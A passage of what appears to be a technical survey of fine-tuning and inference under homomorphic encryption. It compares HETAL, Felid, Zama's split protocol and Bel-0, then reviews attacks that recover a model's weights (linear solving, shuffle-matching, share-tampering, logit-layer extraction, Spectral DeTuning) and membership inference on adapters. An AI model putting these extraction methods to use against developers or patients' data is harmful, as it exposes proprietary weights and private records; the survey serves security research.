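Between these multiplications, a transformer has to work out how much each token should draw on the others, a process called attention. For each token it calculates a query, a key and a value, which are all rows of numbers. It compares every query with every key to get a score, then mixes the values according to the scores. The softmax function first turns a token's scores x₁, x₂, … into positive shares that add up to one:

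softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − m)

Here m is the largest score. Subtracting it leaves the shares unchanged but stops the exponentials from becoming enormous.

CKKS cannot directly compute a maximum, an exponential or a division. As in bootstrapping, the server has to replace each with a polynomial that approximates it only within a limited range. A wider range or a smaller error generally takes more multiplications in a row, and so more bootstrapping. *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.6 milliseconds for a multiplication of two ciphertexts and 159 milliseconds for a bootstrap.

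Choosing the range is harder when training a model than when running a finished one, because the scores change as the weights change. When Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits, the largest input to softmax rose from 0.38 to over 100.

Clipping large inputs to the edge of the range can ruin the result. Suppose an approximation works between −8 and 8 and the scores are 8, 10 and 13. The correct shares are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. Clipping turns all three scores into 8, so each share becomes one third. HETAL first subtracts the largest score, which gives −5, −3 and 0, all within the range. To find the larger of two encrypted numbers a and b, the server uses a polynomial c that is close to 1 when a is at least b and close to 0 otherwise, and computes a·c + b·(1 − c). This way, the approximation covers scores from −128 to 128. Its largest error on 300 million random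 inputs was about 0.02.

Rho and colleagues removed softmax from the attention layers altogether. Their model weighs tokens by a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ:

weight = exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / (2√n))

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two rows, and n is their width. The kernel needs no maximum, and since the weights don't have to add up to one, it needs no division by an encrypted number either. The exponent is never positive, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The server can approximate the exponential with

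exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

which takes k squarings. For x = −1, three squarings give 0.344 and ten give 0.3677, while the true value is 0.3679. The range still matters. With three squarings the formula works down to −8, but at −24 it gives 256 when the correct answer is practically zero.

On the same set of scores, the kernel took 1.44 seconds and HETAL's softmax took 8.99 seconds. Replacing softmax with the kernel changes the model, so a developer whose existing model uses softmax could not expect its weights to work unchanged.

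### Gradients and the optimizer

Comparing the prediction with the label is one of the easier steps. In a classifier that ends in softmax, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the final scores is P − Y, where P is the list of predicted probabilities and Y is the label, written as a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The server can compute this by subtracting the encrypted Y from the encrypted P, without calculating the loss, which is needed only to decide when to stop training.

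The server then carries this gradient back through the layers. If G is the encrypted gradient at a layer's output, and ᵀ means swapping the rows and columns of a matrix, calculus gives

- gradient for B: (XA)ᵀG
- gradient for A: Xᵀ(GBᵀ)
- gradient for the layer below: GWᵀ + (GBᵀ)Aᵀ

The only product in the backward pass that involves a full-sized weight matrix is GWᵀ, and the server has W unencrypted. All the others involve the narrow adapter matrices, so the adapter saves as much work in the backward pass as in the forward pass. But the server must keep the encrypted activations of every layer until the backward pass reaches them.

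The last part of the step is the update, and the standard method, AdamW, is awkward to run on ciphertexts. For every number θ that it trains, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out some minor terms, it changes θ to

θ − γ·m / (√v + ε)

where γ sets the size of the step and ε, often around 10⁻¹², prevents division by zero. Numbers with large gradients get proportionally smaller steps. Under encryption, the server has to approximate both a square root and a division, and the result of the division can lie anywhere between about 1 and a trillion. No polynomial of reasonable size follows such a curve.

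Rho and colleagues moved ε under the root, so the update divides by √(v + ε), and made ε larger. That leaves only the inverse square root to approximate, over a narrower range. If ε were 0.01, for example, the function's values would only run from 10 down to about 1. But a parameter whose v is much smaller than ε now gets a smaller step than AdamW would have given it. Rho and colleagues chose a different ε for each task, weighing model quality against the accuracy of the approximation. That choice would be difficult for whoever runs the server if they could see neither the gradients nor the results.

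Each ciphertext that contains trained weights has to go through this calculation, usually with a bootstrap. In their model, full fine-tuning involves 368 such ciphertexts and the adapter version 15. The time for the update fell by the same factor, as these timings for one training step on a single graphics processor show:

| Part of the step | Full fine-tuning, softmax | Adapter, softmax | Adapter, Gaussian kernel |
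|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformer layers | 169.2 s | 65.2 s | 49.2 s |
| Classification head | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Optimizer | 252.8 s | 10.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Total | 423.6 s | 77.0 s | 61.0 s |

The classification head is the final layer, which turns activations into scores for the possible answers. The complete design is 6.94 times faster than full fine-tuning with softmax. The adapter alone makes the step 5.5 times faster, and the kernel adds comparatively little.

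### From one layer to a small transformer

Early systems trained only the classification head. In HETAL, the hospital runs a public pre-trained model on its own machine to convert each example into 768 numbers, then encrypts only those numbers and the label. The server trains a single layer on the encrypted data. For the ten digits of MNIST, this layer has 7,690 weights. The numbers still need encryption because earlier researchers had recovered 50 to 70% of the words in a text from numbers of this kind.

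After each epoch (one pass through the training examples), the HETAL server calculates encrypted scores for a separate validation set and sends them to the hospital. The hospital decrypts them, works out the loss and tells the server only whether to stop. The hospital keeps the decrypted scores to itself, which limits the danger of sharing decrypted CKKS results. Lee and colleagues write that the stop signal "does not seem to be useful" to a server trying to obtain the data, but they do not prove it.

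Encrypted training ran on a single A40 graphics processor, using four image datasets and one text dataset. The runs took between 567 and 3,442 seconds. Accuracy was at most 0.51 percentage points lower than with unencrypted training, and it was slightly higher on the text dataset.

These times look practical partly because encryption covers very little of the work. A hospital that can run the pre-trained model on all its records could train one more layer without encryption, with hardly any extra computation. Lee and colleagues have in mind a client who lacks the expertise to do this and a server operator who wants to keep the training settings private.

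In *I can't see it but I can Fine-tune it*, Panzade, Takabi and Cai (2024) present BlindTuner, which uses HETAL's encrypted routines with a different public image model. It reached 97.75% on MNIST in 37.8 minutes, while the older system Glyph needed eight days. They also report that BlindTuner is 1.5 times faster than HETAL, and say they ran HETAL on their own workstation. But the HETAL times they list, 57.3715 minutes for MNIST and 51.905 for the image set CIFAR-10, match HETAL's published times to the last digit. The comparison is therefore probably between BlindTuner on their V100 processor and HETAL on the A40 that Lee and colleagues used, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

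Rho and colleagues went further and trained adapters inside the attention layers. Their model follows the design of BERT, an older language model that classifies text, but has only two layers. The six attention adapters contain 18,432 numbers in total. One epoch on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, still took 202 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. Full fine-tuning with softmax would have taken 822 hours, so the speedup over a whole task was about fourfold, less than the single-step timings suggest.

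Rho and colleagues tested the model on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Without encryption, full fine-tuning scored an average of 0.7068 with softmax and 0.7098 with the Gaussian kernel, so the kernel did no harm. Switching to adapters reduced the average to 0.6772, and training under encryption reduced it further to 0.6621. The encrypted runs also used the altered optimizer, so encryption may not account for all of the last drop. The comparison also favours the unencrypted models, whose scores are each the best of ten runs.

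Using adapters therefore lowered this model's scores more than encryption did. Thinking Machines had found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but the adapters here have a rank of only 2 and sit in a very small model. The results also varied widely between tasks. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 0.2688 with full fine-tuning to 0.1575 with the encrypted adapter. On RTE, a yes-or-no task, the encrypted model answered 60% of the questions correctly and the fully fine-tuned one 59%, so neither did much better than guessing.

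Felid, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps this design and speeds up the encrypted arithmetic. Rho and colleagues pack each record into its own ciphertexts, row by row, so their server needs many rotations for every matrix multiplication. Felid packs several records together, column by column, with their matching entries next to each other. With 16 records of 128 tokens, a column has 2,048 entries, and a ciphertext with 32,768 slots holds 16 columns. The server can multiply whole columns by unencrypted weights and add the resulting ciphertexts, so it needs far fewer rotations.

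For a batch of 16, this reduces by a factor of 213 the rotations needed to multiply by the base weights. In the adapter products, it reduces rotations and key switching after multiplications by a factor of 21. Zhang and colleagues also rearranged the calculation of distances between queries and keys, so it takes three multiplications in a row instead of seven. They built functions into the bootstrapping step, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the server refreshes a ciphertext and applies the function at the same time. Overall, Felid reduces the number of bootstraps by a factor of 2.5.

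Felid takes 650 seconds for a training step on 16 records, or about 41 seconds per record. Zhang and colleagues report that it is eight times as fast as the earlier system by Rho and colleagues. Rho and colleagues had reported 61 seconds per record on one graphics processor, only 1.5 times as long, so the factor of eight must come from a different measurement of their system, presumably under the same conditions as Felid. At Felid's speed, a hospital would need about 34 hours to train a two-layer model on 1,000 records for three epochs.

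### The split arrangement

Much of this computation comes from softmax, the optimizer and bootstrapping. Frery and colleagues at the encryption company Zama split the work, moving these parts to the hospital's machine. The hospital sees the result of every multiplication by the base weights, which does no harm because those weights are public.

The server only multiplies encrypted activations and gradients by W. The hospital rounds the activations to 8-bit integers before encrypting them, because the scheme works with integers. After decrypting XW, the hospital adds its own (XA)B and applies the ordinary softmax. It can update A and B with standard AdamW.

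The server therefore never multiplies two ciphertexts or bootstraps, but this requires the hospital to stay online throughout. Each layer of the model used, Llama-3.2-1B, needs four exchanges in each direction: one for the queries, keys and values together, one for the attention output, and two for the feed-forward block. With 16 layers, that makes about 128 exchanges per training step.

The hospital keeps its messages small by sending a short seed in place of the random half of each ciphertext, and the server regenerates that half from the seed. A block of 2,048 activations takes 2,048 bytes unencrypted and 9,992 bytes encrypted. The server's reply takes 13,312 bytes for the same number of results.

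Frery and colleagues first tested the rounding without encryption, in runs of 2,500 steps on a set of mathematics problems. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives two tokens equal probability scores 2. The 8-bit model ended at 33.4 with one fixed scale for rounding all activations in a layer. It reached 1.2391 with a new scale for every token and a separate one for each column of weights, compared with 1.2381 without rounding.

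These figures come from unencrypted training and show that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for fine-tuning. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training over only five steps, and the loss was almost identical in both.

One encrypted step on a single 16-token text took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor, or 216 seconds per token. At that rate, 2,500 steps of the same size would take 100 days. One step on a 128-token record like those Rho and colleagues used would take almost eight hours, though Llama-3.2-1B has eight times as many layers as their model, each almost three times as wide. Frery and colleagues expect the time to fall in proportion to the number of servers, since different servers can process different tokens.

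The hospital has little to compute. Frery and colleagues estimate its share of the step at about 86.5 million arithmetic operations, but their formula counts the adapter's work for only one of the 16 tokens and leaves out encryption and decryption. Correcting the token count gives about 630 million operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second.

With public weights, though, the hospital could run the whole step without encryption on the graphics processor that acted as the server here, and finish far sooner. Splitting the work makes more sense when the model is too large for the hospital's own hardware, but then the encrypted multiplications take longer too. Kanpak and colleagues call training under encryption "impractical at this scale" for pre-trained transformers, so their clients train without it.

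### Encrypted inference on larger models

Encrypted inference, which means running a finished model on encrypted text, has advanced much further. Fan and colleagues had already run Llama-3-8B this way. On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview that runs the similar Llama 3.1 8B. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second on eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens a second. Prompts can have up to 128 tokens, the length that took Fan and colleagues just over six minutes on a single processor.

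These speeds suggest how long encrypted fine-tuning of a larger model might take. Bel-0 takes at most five seconds to run a forward pass through a 128-token prompt, so the forward passes for three epochs on 1,000 records of that length would take about four hours. Frery and colleagues use the common rule that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, which would bring the total to about 12.5 hours. The adapter products and the optimizer would add to that time.

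This rough estimate leaves out several things that make training harder. In inference the weights never change, so engineers can measure the range of the activations in advance and fit their polynomials to it. In training the range can grow by a factor of several hundred, as HETAL showed for softmax. Memory is also a problem. Bel-0 limits prompt and answer together to 513 tokens, partly because the encrypted keys and values of all earlier tokens have to stay in the processors' memory. Training would also have to store the other activations of all 32 layers for the backward pass. Nobody appears to have published encrypted adapter training for a model of this size with the server doing all the computation, and Felid still uses two layers.

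Confidentiality also depends on how keys are handled. In the public preview, all users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext, including Belfort, can decrypt it. This does not match De Poorter's description, in which "only the user holds the key" to read the answer. Belfort states openly that the preview offers no real confidentiality and tells people to enter only test data.

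The speed measurements remain valid, since the server does the same work regardless of who knows the key. Belfort chose a shared key because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key, and sharing one means storing only one set. Testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to have future users generate theirs on their own devices. If a fine-tuning service used a shared key as the preview does, anyone who knew the key and obtained the ciphertexts could read the patient records and the finished adapter. The hospital could use its own key instead, but would have to upload the 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys once, before sending the first record.

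## Keeping the weights from the fine-tuning party

Encrypting the examples protects the hospital's data but does not by itself protect the developer's weights. Every layer combines the data with the weights, so anyone who can read the results may be able to work out the weights. How much the fine-tuning party learns about the weights depends on which results it can decrypt, and the split arrangement lets it decrypt the most.

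### Solving for the weights

In the split arrangement, the hospital knows every row x that it encrypts and decrypts the product xW that the server returns. Suppose W is a secret 2 by 2 matrix. The hospital sends (1, 2) and gets (8, 11), then sends (3, 1) and gets (14, 8). If p and q are the two numbers in the first column of W, then

p + 2q = 8
3p + q = 14

so p = 4 and q = 2. The second column works the same way and gives 1 and 5, so W has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 5). Two products were enough because neither input is a multiple of the other. If the hospital had sent (2, 4) the second time, it would have gotten (16, 22), which is twice the first answer and adds nothing.

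A matrix with an input width of 2,048 has 2,048 unknowns in each column, so the hospital needs 2,048 independent rows. Each token supplies one. Frery and colleagues used 16 tokens per training step in their timing test, so 128 steps would supply enough rows. At the speed they reported, this takes about five days, and the hospital collects rows for every layer at the same time. It can do this while following the protocol, by keeping a copy of what it decrypts.

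Some matrices in the model, Llama-3.2-1B, have an input width of 8,192, so recovering them from the forward pass alone would take four times as many tokens. But the hospital also decrypts the products GWᵀ in the backward pass. For these matrices, each row of G has only 2,048 entries, so 2,048 independent gradients are enough to determine the matrix.

The decrypted products are approximate, which makes the weights harder to recover. The scheme reserves 27 bits for each result and guarantees only the top 12. Solving the equations can magnify the errors, especially if the rows are similar, so an honest-but-curious hospital would probably collect many more than 2,048 tokens and look for the weights that fit best.

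A malicious hospital could avoid this problem, because the server can't see what it is multiplying. The hospital could encrypt a row with 2^18 (262,144) in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and the server would return the first row of W multiplied by 262,144. The server stores the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, and the noise affects only the lowest 15 bits, which hold values up to about 32,768. Dividing by 262,144 and rounding should therefore give every weight in that row exactly. Frery and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds for multiplying one encrypted row by a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, so reading all 2,048 rows this way would take about eight minutes.

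The protocol is designed for a public base model, so a developer with secret weights could not use it as it stands.

### Shuffling the results

Several systems for encrypted inference are designed to hide the weights while keeping the speed of the split arrangement. Their servers shuffle each list of results before returning it to the client. A function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it to the shuffled list and the server can restore the order afterwards. A list of 100 numbers has more than 10^157 possible orders, which is too many to guess.

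The client may not need to guess, as *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed for a system called SAFHIRE. In the small example, a client that sends (1, 0) gets back a 4 and a 1 in an unknown order, and so learns which two numbers are in the first row of W. SAFHIRE also relies on noise in the results, but rounding removes it, because decryption only works if the noise is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values. The client can send one such query for each input, plus one with all zeros, to get a sorted list of the weights attached to each input (with any constant that the layer adds included).

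Kim and Lee ran the attack on ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. They recovered the sorted lists for all 21 layers without error, using 5,712 queries. Drawing a new shuffle for every query did not help the server.

Sorted lists are enough to identify a model, but not to reconstruct a working one. Kim and Lee used them to tell apart 20 networks trained from different random starting points, and to match 15 fine-tuned networks to the ones they came from. When they raised the noise to 100 times the level that exact decryption tolerates, they could still identify all 20 networks. At 1,000 times that level, identification failed, but the classifier's accuracy dropped from 82% to 59%.

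Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered nearly all the information in the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. In their attack, the client repeatedly submits the same prompt. The server shuffles the activations differently each time, but their values barely change because the protocol's rounding adds a random error of only about 2^-18. If one reply is 0.310, 0.802, 0.517 and the next is 0.518, 0.310, 0.801, the client can easily tell which numbers belong together. More than 98% of the matches were correct.

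Once the client has put all the replies into the same order, it can solve for the weights as before. The rounding errors even provide the small differences between rows that are needed to solve the equations. The client never learns the original order of the rows and columns, but a model with consistently reordered matrices gives the same answers.

At commercial prices, the queries would have cost less than a dollar for each model. The stolen copy of GPT-2 was worse than the original, with a perplexity of 47.9 compared with 21.1, but at most six minutes of further training brought that down to 21.2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. However, the attack works even if the client follows the protocol, so a proof that assumes honest-but-curious clients would not rule it out.

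### Clients that cheat

Other protocols hide every activation from the client by splitting each intermediate value into two random-looking shares that add up to it. The client holds one share and the server holds the other, and neither share alone reveals anything about the value.

These protocols usually assume that the client follows the rules. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how a client that breaks them can bypass a ReLU. Suppose an intermediate value is −5, the sum of a client share of 12 and a server share of −17. ReLU should turn −5 into 0, and the client should learn nothing about how far below zero the value was. A cheating client changes its share to 112, which makes the value 95, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its share of the result, which brings the value back to −5.

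The client does this everywhere to turn the network into a chain of matrix multiplications, then solves for the weights from the final outputs. The attack recovered the weights exactly and needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only a model's ordinary outputs.

To stop it, the server can attach an authentication tag to the client's share. The client can't calculate a valid tag for a different number, so the server notices the change. In Muse, the protocol that Lehmkuhl and colleagues built on this idea, the phase after the client submits its input was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than in an equivalent protocol that assumes honest clients. Most of the extra resources go to a preparation phase. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) put Muse's total resource use at about 15 times that of Delphi, the protocol it extends.

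Later systems reduced the tags' overhead. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues published SIMC in 2022. According to Fang and colleagues, it reduced communication by a factor of more than 28 and computation by a factor of at least four. CRISP reduces SIMC's communication by up to 94% and its running time by up to 43%.

Fang and colleagues also found a weakness in SIMC, which evaluates functions such as ReLU with garbled circuits. These circuits let two parties compute a function without seeing each other's inputs. Combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits would let a client learn each ReLU's inputs and outputs. Fang and colleagues used such inputs and outputs for one layer of a small image network to recover the layer's weights by ordinary linear regression, with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

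These defences cover inference. In fine-tuning, gradients also pass through the secret weights, so a client could tamper with its shares in the backward pass, and the server would need tags there too.

### What the noise in a ciphertext reveals

The data-encrypted arrangement avoids these attacks because the hospital decrypts only the final predictions. However, Rho and colleagues write that "our proposed approach does not address the model weight stealing problem". The hospital receives the embedding layer of the base model unencrypted. The other weights stay on the server, but nobody has proved that they are safe there.

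One possible leak is the returned ciphertext, which contains more than the prediction. Semantic security hides the data, but it doesn't guarantee the privacy of the computation, as Döttling and Dujmovic point out in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*.

In the toy scheme with the key s = 7, the ciphertext (123, 62) held the number 2 with an error of 1, and (456, 494) held the number 3 with an error of 2. Suppose the server multiplies these by two secret weights and adds the results. Weights 3 and 1 give 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9, and weights 0 and 3 also give 0 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 9. But the total error is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 in the first case, so removing the mask gives 905, while in the second case it is 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6, which gives 906. The hospital has the key and chose the original errors itself, so it can tell which of the two pairs of weights the server used.

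The first number in the returned pair also reveals the weights. It is 825 in one case and 368 in the other, and the hospital can check each against 123 and 456. The server can hide this number by adding a fresh encryption of zero, but the old error remains in the sum.

Every multiplication of two ciphertexts increases the noise considerably, so a client might be able to estimate from the noise how many layers a secret network has, according to *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018).

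A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation beyond the decrypted result. The usual way to achieve this is noise flooding, which a key-holder can also use before sharing a decrypted CKKS result. Here the server adds the noise before returning the ciphertext. In the toy scheme, the server could add a random whole number from −30 to 30. The hospital would then see a value from 875 to 935 with the first pair of weights and from 876 to 936 with the second. It could identify the pair only if it saw 875 or 936, which has a 1 in 61 chance of happening with either pair.

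That is still far too likely for a real system, which needs noise enormously larger than the original error. According to *XONN* (2019), the paper on the inference system Gazelle described such protection, but Gazelle's code did not include it, and adding noise flooding would make the encrypted part 3 to 3.6 times slower.

With CKKS, the noise also makes the answer less precise. Researchers have proved that CKKS has circuit privacy if the noise is exponentially large in the security level, and that an efficient attacker can break that privacy if the noise is smaller.

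Sanitization is an alternative in which the server bootstraps the ciphertext several times, adding much less noise each time. Each round makes the error depend less on the earlier computation, until the ciphertext looks like a fresh encryption of the answer. But this requires several extra bootstraps for every ciphertext the server returns.

Both methods normally assume that the hospital made its keys and ciphertexts correctly. A malicious hospital could make faulty ones so that the result reveals more. Döttling and Dujmovic work on schemes that keep the computation private even then.

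### Copying a model through its answers

Circuit privacy doesn't protect against what the answers reveal. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that ordinary answers from a commercial service could reveal an entire layer of weights.

The attack targeted the final layer, which turns the last row of activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that row has only two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the two rows of the final weight matrix. An attacker who collects three of these lists will find that the third is a mixture of the first two, so the width must be two. The attacker also learns the matrix, except for how its two rows have been mixed.

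Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer of OpenAI's older models ada and babbage for less than $20, and learned that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on an interface that returned probabilities for a few top tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

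A service that works on encrypted data would have trouble making such changes. To return only the winning token, it would have to compare encrypted scores, which is slow, so the simplest design sends the customer every score. This matters for a model that writes text, but a hospital that uses the model to choose between three diagnoses gets only three scores, too few for this attack on a model with thousands of activations per row.

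Nobody has come close to extracting a whole large model from its answers. Kim and Lee cite an earlier attack that used about 370,000 to 3 million queries on networks with 4,000 to 100,000 weights.

Copying what a model does is easier than recovering its weights. In distillation, someone trains their own model to imitate another model's answers. Kim and Lee tried this on their ResNet-20, which is right 82.9% of the time. A new network trained on its scores for 5,000 images reached 71.6%. It reached 74.7% when they also used what the shuffling attack had revealed about the sizes of the weights. But the same kind of information from an unrelated network gave 74.0%, so very little of the gain came from the attacked model's weights.

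Distillation is a practical concern for companies. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A developer that can read prompts can look for such campaigns and block the accounts. In the data-encrypted arrangement, the developer sees only who sends ciphertexts, how many and when. For now, the slowness of encrypted computation limits copying more than any defence does, but this protection will shrink as encrypted inference gets faster. Rho and colleagues needed 26.5 seconds to run their two-layer model on one encrypted text, so 16 million texts would take a single graphics processor more than 13 years.

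### Encrypting the weights instead

In the weight-encrypted arrangement, the hospital computes on weights encrypted under the developer's key. Its own records can stay unencrypted, so the first multiplication combines unencrypted data with encrypted weights. This produces encrypted activations, so from the second layer on, every large product multiplies two ciphertexts.

The adapter therefore no longer keeps the products with W fast. Going by the measurements of Rho and colleagues, XW takes about 4.6 times as long to compute when W is encrypted, and GWᵀ in the backward pass slows down similarly. But about 70% of the time the adapter saved in their softmax model came from the optimizer, and that saving remains because the optimizer still updates only A and B.

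In Rho and colleagues' tests with softmax, the two transformer layers took 65 seconds per step with adapters and 169 seconds with full fine-tuning, which encrypts the large weight matrices. Fine-tuning adapters with W encrypted would probably take between 65 and 169 seconds, because full fine-tuning also calculates a gradient for every weight, which an adapter doesn't need.

Encrypted weights also take up far more space. With the CKKS parameters that Li and Micciancio used, a ciphertext needs about 174 bytes per number. A model with a billion weights would need roughly 174 gigabytes, and one with eight billion would need about 1.4 terabytes, not counting the activations needed for the backward pass.

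The hospital can't read the weights, the activations, the finished adapter or the loss, although it can still change the weights. Training can continue without the hospital seeing the loss, but the hospital can't tell whether the model is improving or whether a value has left the range where a polynomial approximation is accurate. To find out, it has to send the developer a ciphertext and ask for the decrypted number.

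Every such request is risky for the developer. A raw CKKS result can reveal the key, and with it the entire model, so the developer has to add noise to each result. The hospital could also send an encrypted weight and claim it is the loss. If the developer returns only one number per request, a run with 2,500 requests would reveal only a few thousand of a billion weights. If the developer returned all 32,768 slots of each ciphertext, the same run could reveal about 82 million.

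The hospital also risks exposing patient information, because the developer can read everything it decrypts, including every prediction about a patient once the model is in use. The hospital can prevent this by adding a large random number to the encrypted prediction. The developer decrypts the sum but learns nothing useful from it, and the hospital then subtracts the random number. But the developer can't distinguish a prediction disguised this way from a disguised weight, so it can no longer notice a theft. To protect both sides, the hospital would have to prove that the ciphertext contains what the hospital says it does, without revealing the contents.

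### When only the adapter is secret

Some providers fine-tune an open model on private data and want to protect only the result. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) describes a system for this case. The customer runs the public base model on its own machine and sends encrypted activations to the provider whenever they must pass through the fine-tuned adapter. Because the encrypted part is so small, this took only 1.61 seconds per token with a base model of about six billion weights.

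The customer decrypts each result, so the adapter is exposed in the same way as W was in the split arrangement. A customer that sends (1, 0, …, 0) gets the first row of AB. The low rank makes the adapter easier to recover than a full matrix. In a rank-one matrix, all rows are multiples of one another, so if a 2×2 example has first row (2, 4) and first column (2, 3), its last entry must be 6. Likewise, someone who saw both the forward products of a rank-8 adapter and the gradients passing back through it could work out AB from only eight of each.

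Zhang, Zheng and Bao try to prevent this by changing what the provider returns to

(x + s)AB + e (mod q)

where s is a secret row of numbers that stays the same and e is a small random error. They prove that finding AB is as hard as a version of the learning-with-errors problem, provided s is long enough compared with q. They also say that a network may not train successfully with such values for every task, and that the security of the smaller values "still needs further studies".

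More basically, the scheme appears to fail against the attack it was meant to stop. Its proof assumes random inputs, but a customer can choose its own. If the customer sends (1, 0, …, 0) and then a row of zeros, and subtracts the second answer from the first, the term sAB cancels. This leaves the first row of AB with a small error, which the customer can average away by repeating the two queries.

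An equation can look like learning with errors but be easier to solve. ArrowCloak, a scheme for running secret models on customers' devices, scrambles the weights before passing them to an untrusted processor. Its designers also used the hardness of learning with errors to justify its security. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) shows that ArrowCloak's arithmetic and random values don't match those of the real problem, so the scheme doesn't inherit that problem's hardness. The paper's attack recovers the weights without querying the model. One recovered model, which divides images into regions, agreed with the original on 98.35% of its outputs.

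### Comparing several fine-tuned versions

A developer may also want to keep the base model secret while giving customers complete fine-tuned versions, with the adapter already added to the weights. Each customer then has the sum W + AB, but neither the base weights W nor the adapter AB. This is safe only if the customers don't compare their copies.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and each of three adapters has changed a single number:

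| Version | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | (5, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Hospital 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Hospital 3 | (2, 1) | (0, 7) |

At each position, at least two of the three versions have the same number, and that number is the original weight. Comparing only two versions would show where they differ, but not which one had changed.

Real adapters change every number in W, so a majority vote doesn't work, but the changes have a low rank. Horwitz and colleagues used this in their 2024 method, Spectral DeTuning. It takes the average of all the versions as a first guess for W and subtracts it from each version. From each difference it keeps only the r strongest patterns, where r is the rank of the adapters, as an estimate of that version's adapter. It then subtracts the estimated adapters from the versions, averages the results for a better guess, and repeats. They used it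 to recover the original weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral from fine-tuned versions.

*LoREnc* (2026) presents a defence for models on customers' devices that encrypts part of the weights and the adapters. The defence is meant to withstand attacks such as Spectral DeTuning in practice, but it offers no cryptographic guarantee. A developer can avoid Spectral DeTuning by handing over A and B separately and keeping W, because customers then have no altered copies of W to compare.

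## What the finished adapter reveals about the user's data

Homomorphic encryption keeps the hospital's records secret while someone computes on them. But to use the adapter, someone must decrypt either the adapter or the predictions it helps to make, and encryption doesn't limit what those reveal. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model's later users as a separate threat from a curious server.

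How long the records stay secret depends on the arrangement. In the data-encrypted and split arrangements, they stay secret until the hospital chooses to give someone the decrypted adapter or let outsiders see the model's predictions. In the weight-encrypted arrangement, secrecy ends as soon as the fine-tuning party sends the developer the adapter or an undisguised prediction or loss value. In the joint-key arrangement, it ends when the key-holders decrypt the adapter or its predictions for someone.

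A contractor that handles only ciphertexts learns nothing from the adapter, so the risk comes from the developer and from later users. They may be able to copy the adapter without access to its file. Xie and colleagues examined protocols that fine-tune a provider's secret adapter on a customer's data and show the customer some intermediate values. Under one protocol, a customer could build a copy just by recording these values, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of the inputs in a sentiment test. If the provider had previously trained that adapter on another hospital's records, the copy would contain whatever the original had retained of those records.

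### Recognising a training record

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained only on the records of HIV patients, finding that a person's record was in the set would reveal their diagnosis.

A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that records with a low loss were in the training set. This can wrongly flag records that are easy for any model to predict. An attacker who has the base model can correct for this by checking how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on each record. Suppose one record's loss fell from 2.0 to 1.2 and another's from 1.3 to 1.1. The second record has the lower final loss, but the first is more likely to have been in the training set because its loss fell by 0.8 rather than 0.2.

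In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), Ran, He and colleagues tested fifteen attacks of this general kind on adapters for three language models. They trained each model on 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations or 8,000 medical exam questions, then tried to tell 512 training examples from 512 other texts. They report the AUC, which is the chance that an attack scores a random training example above a random other text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

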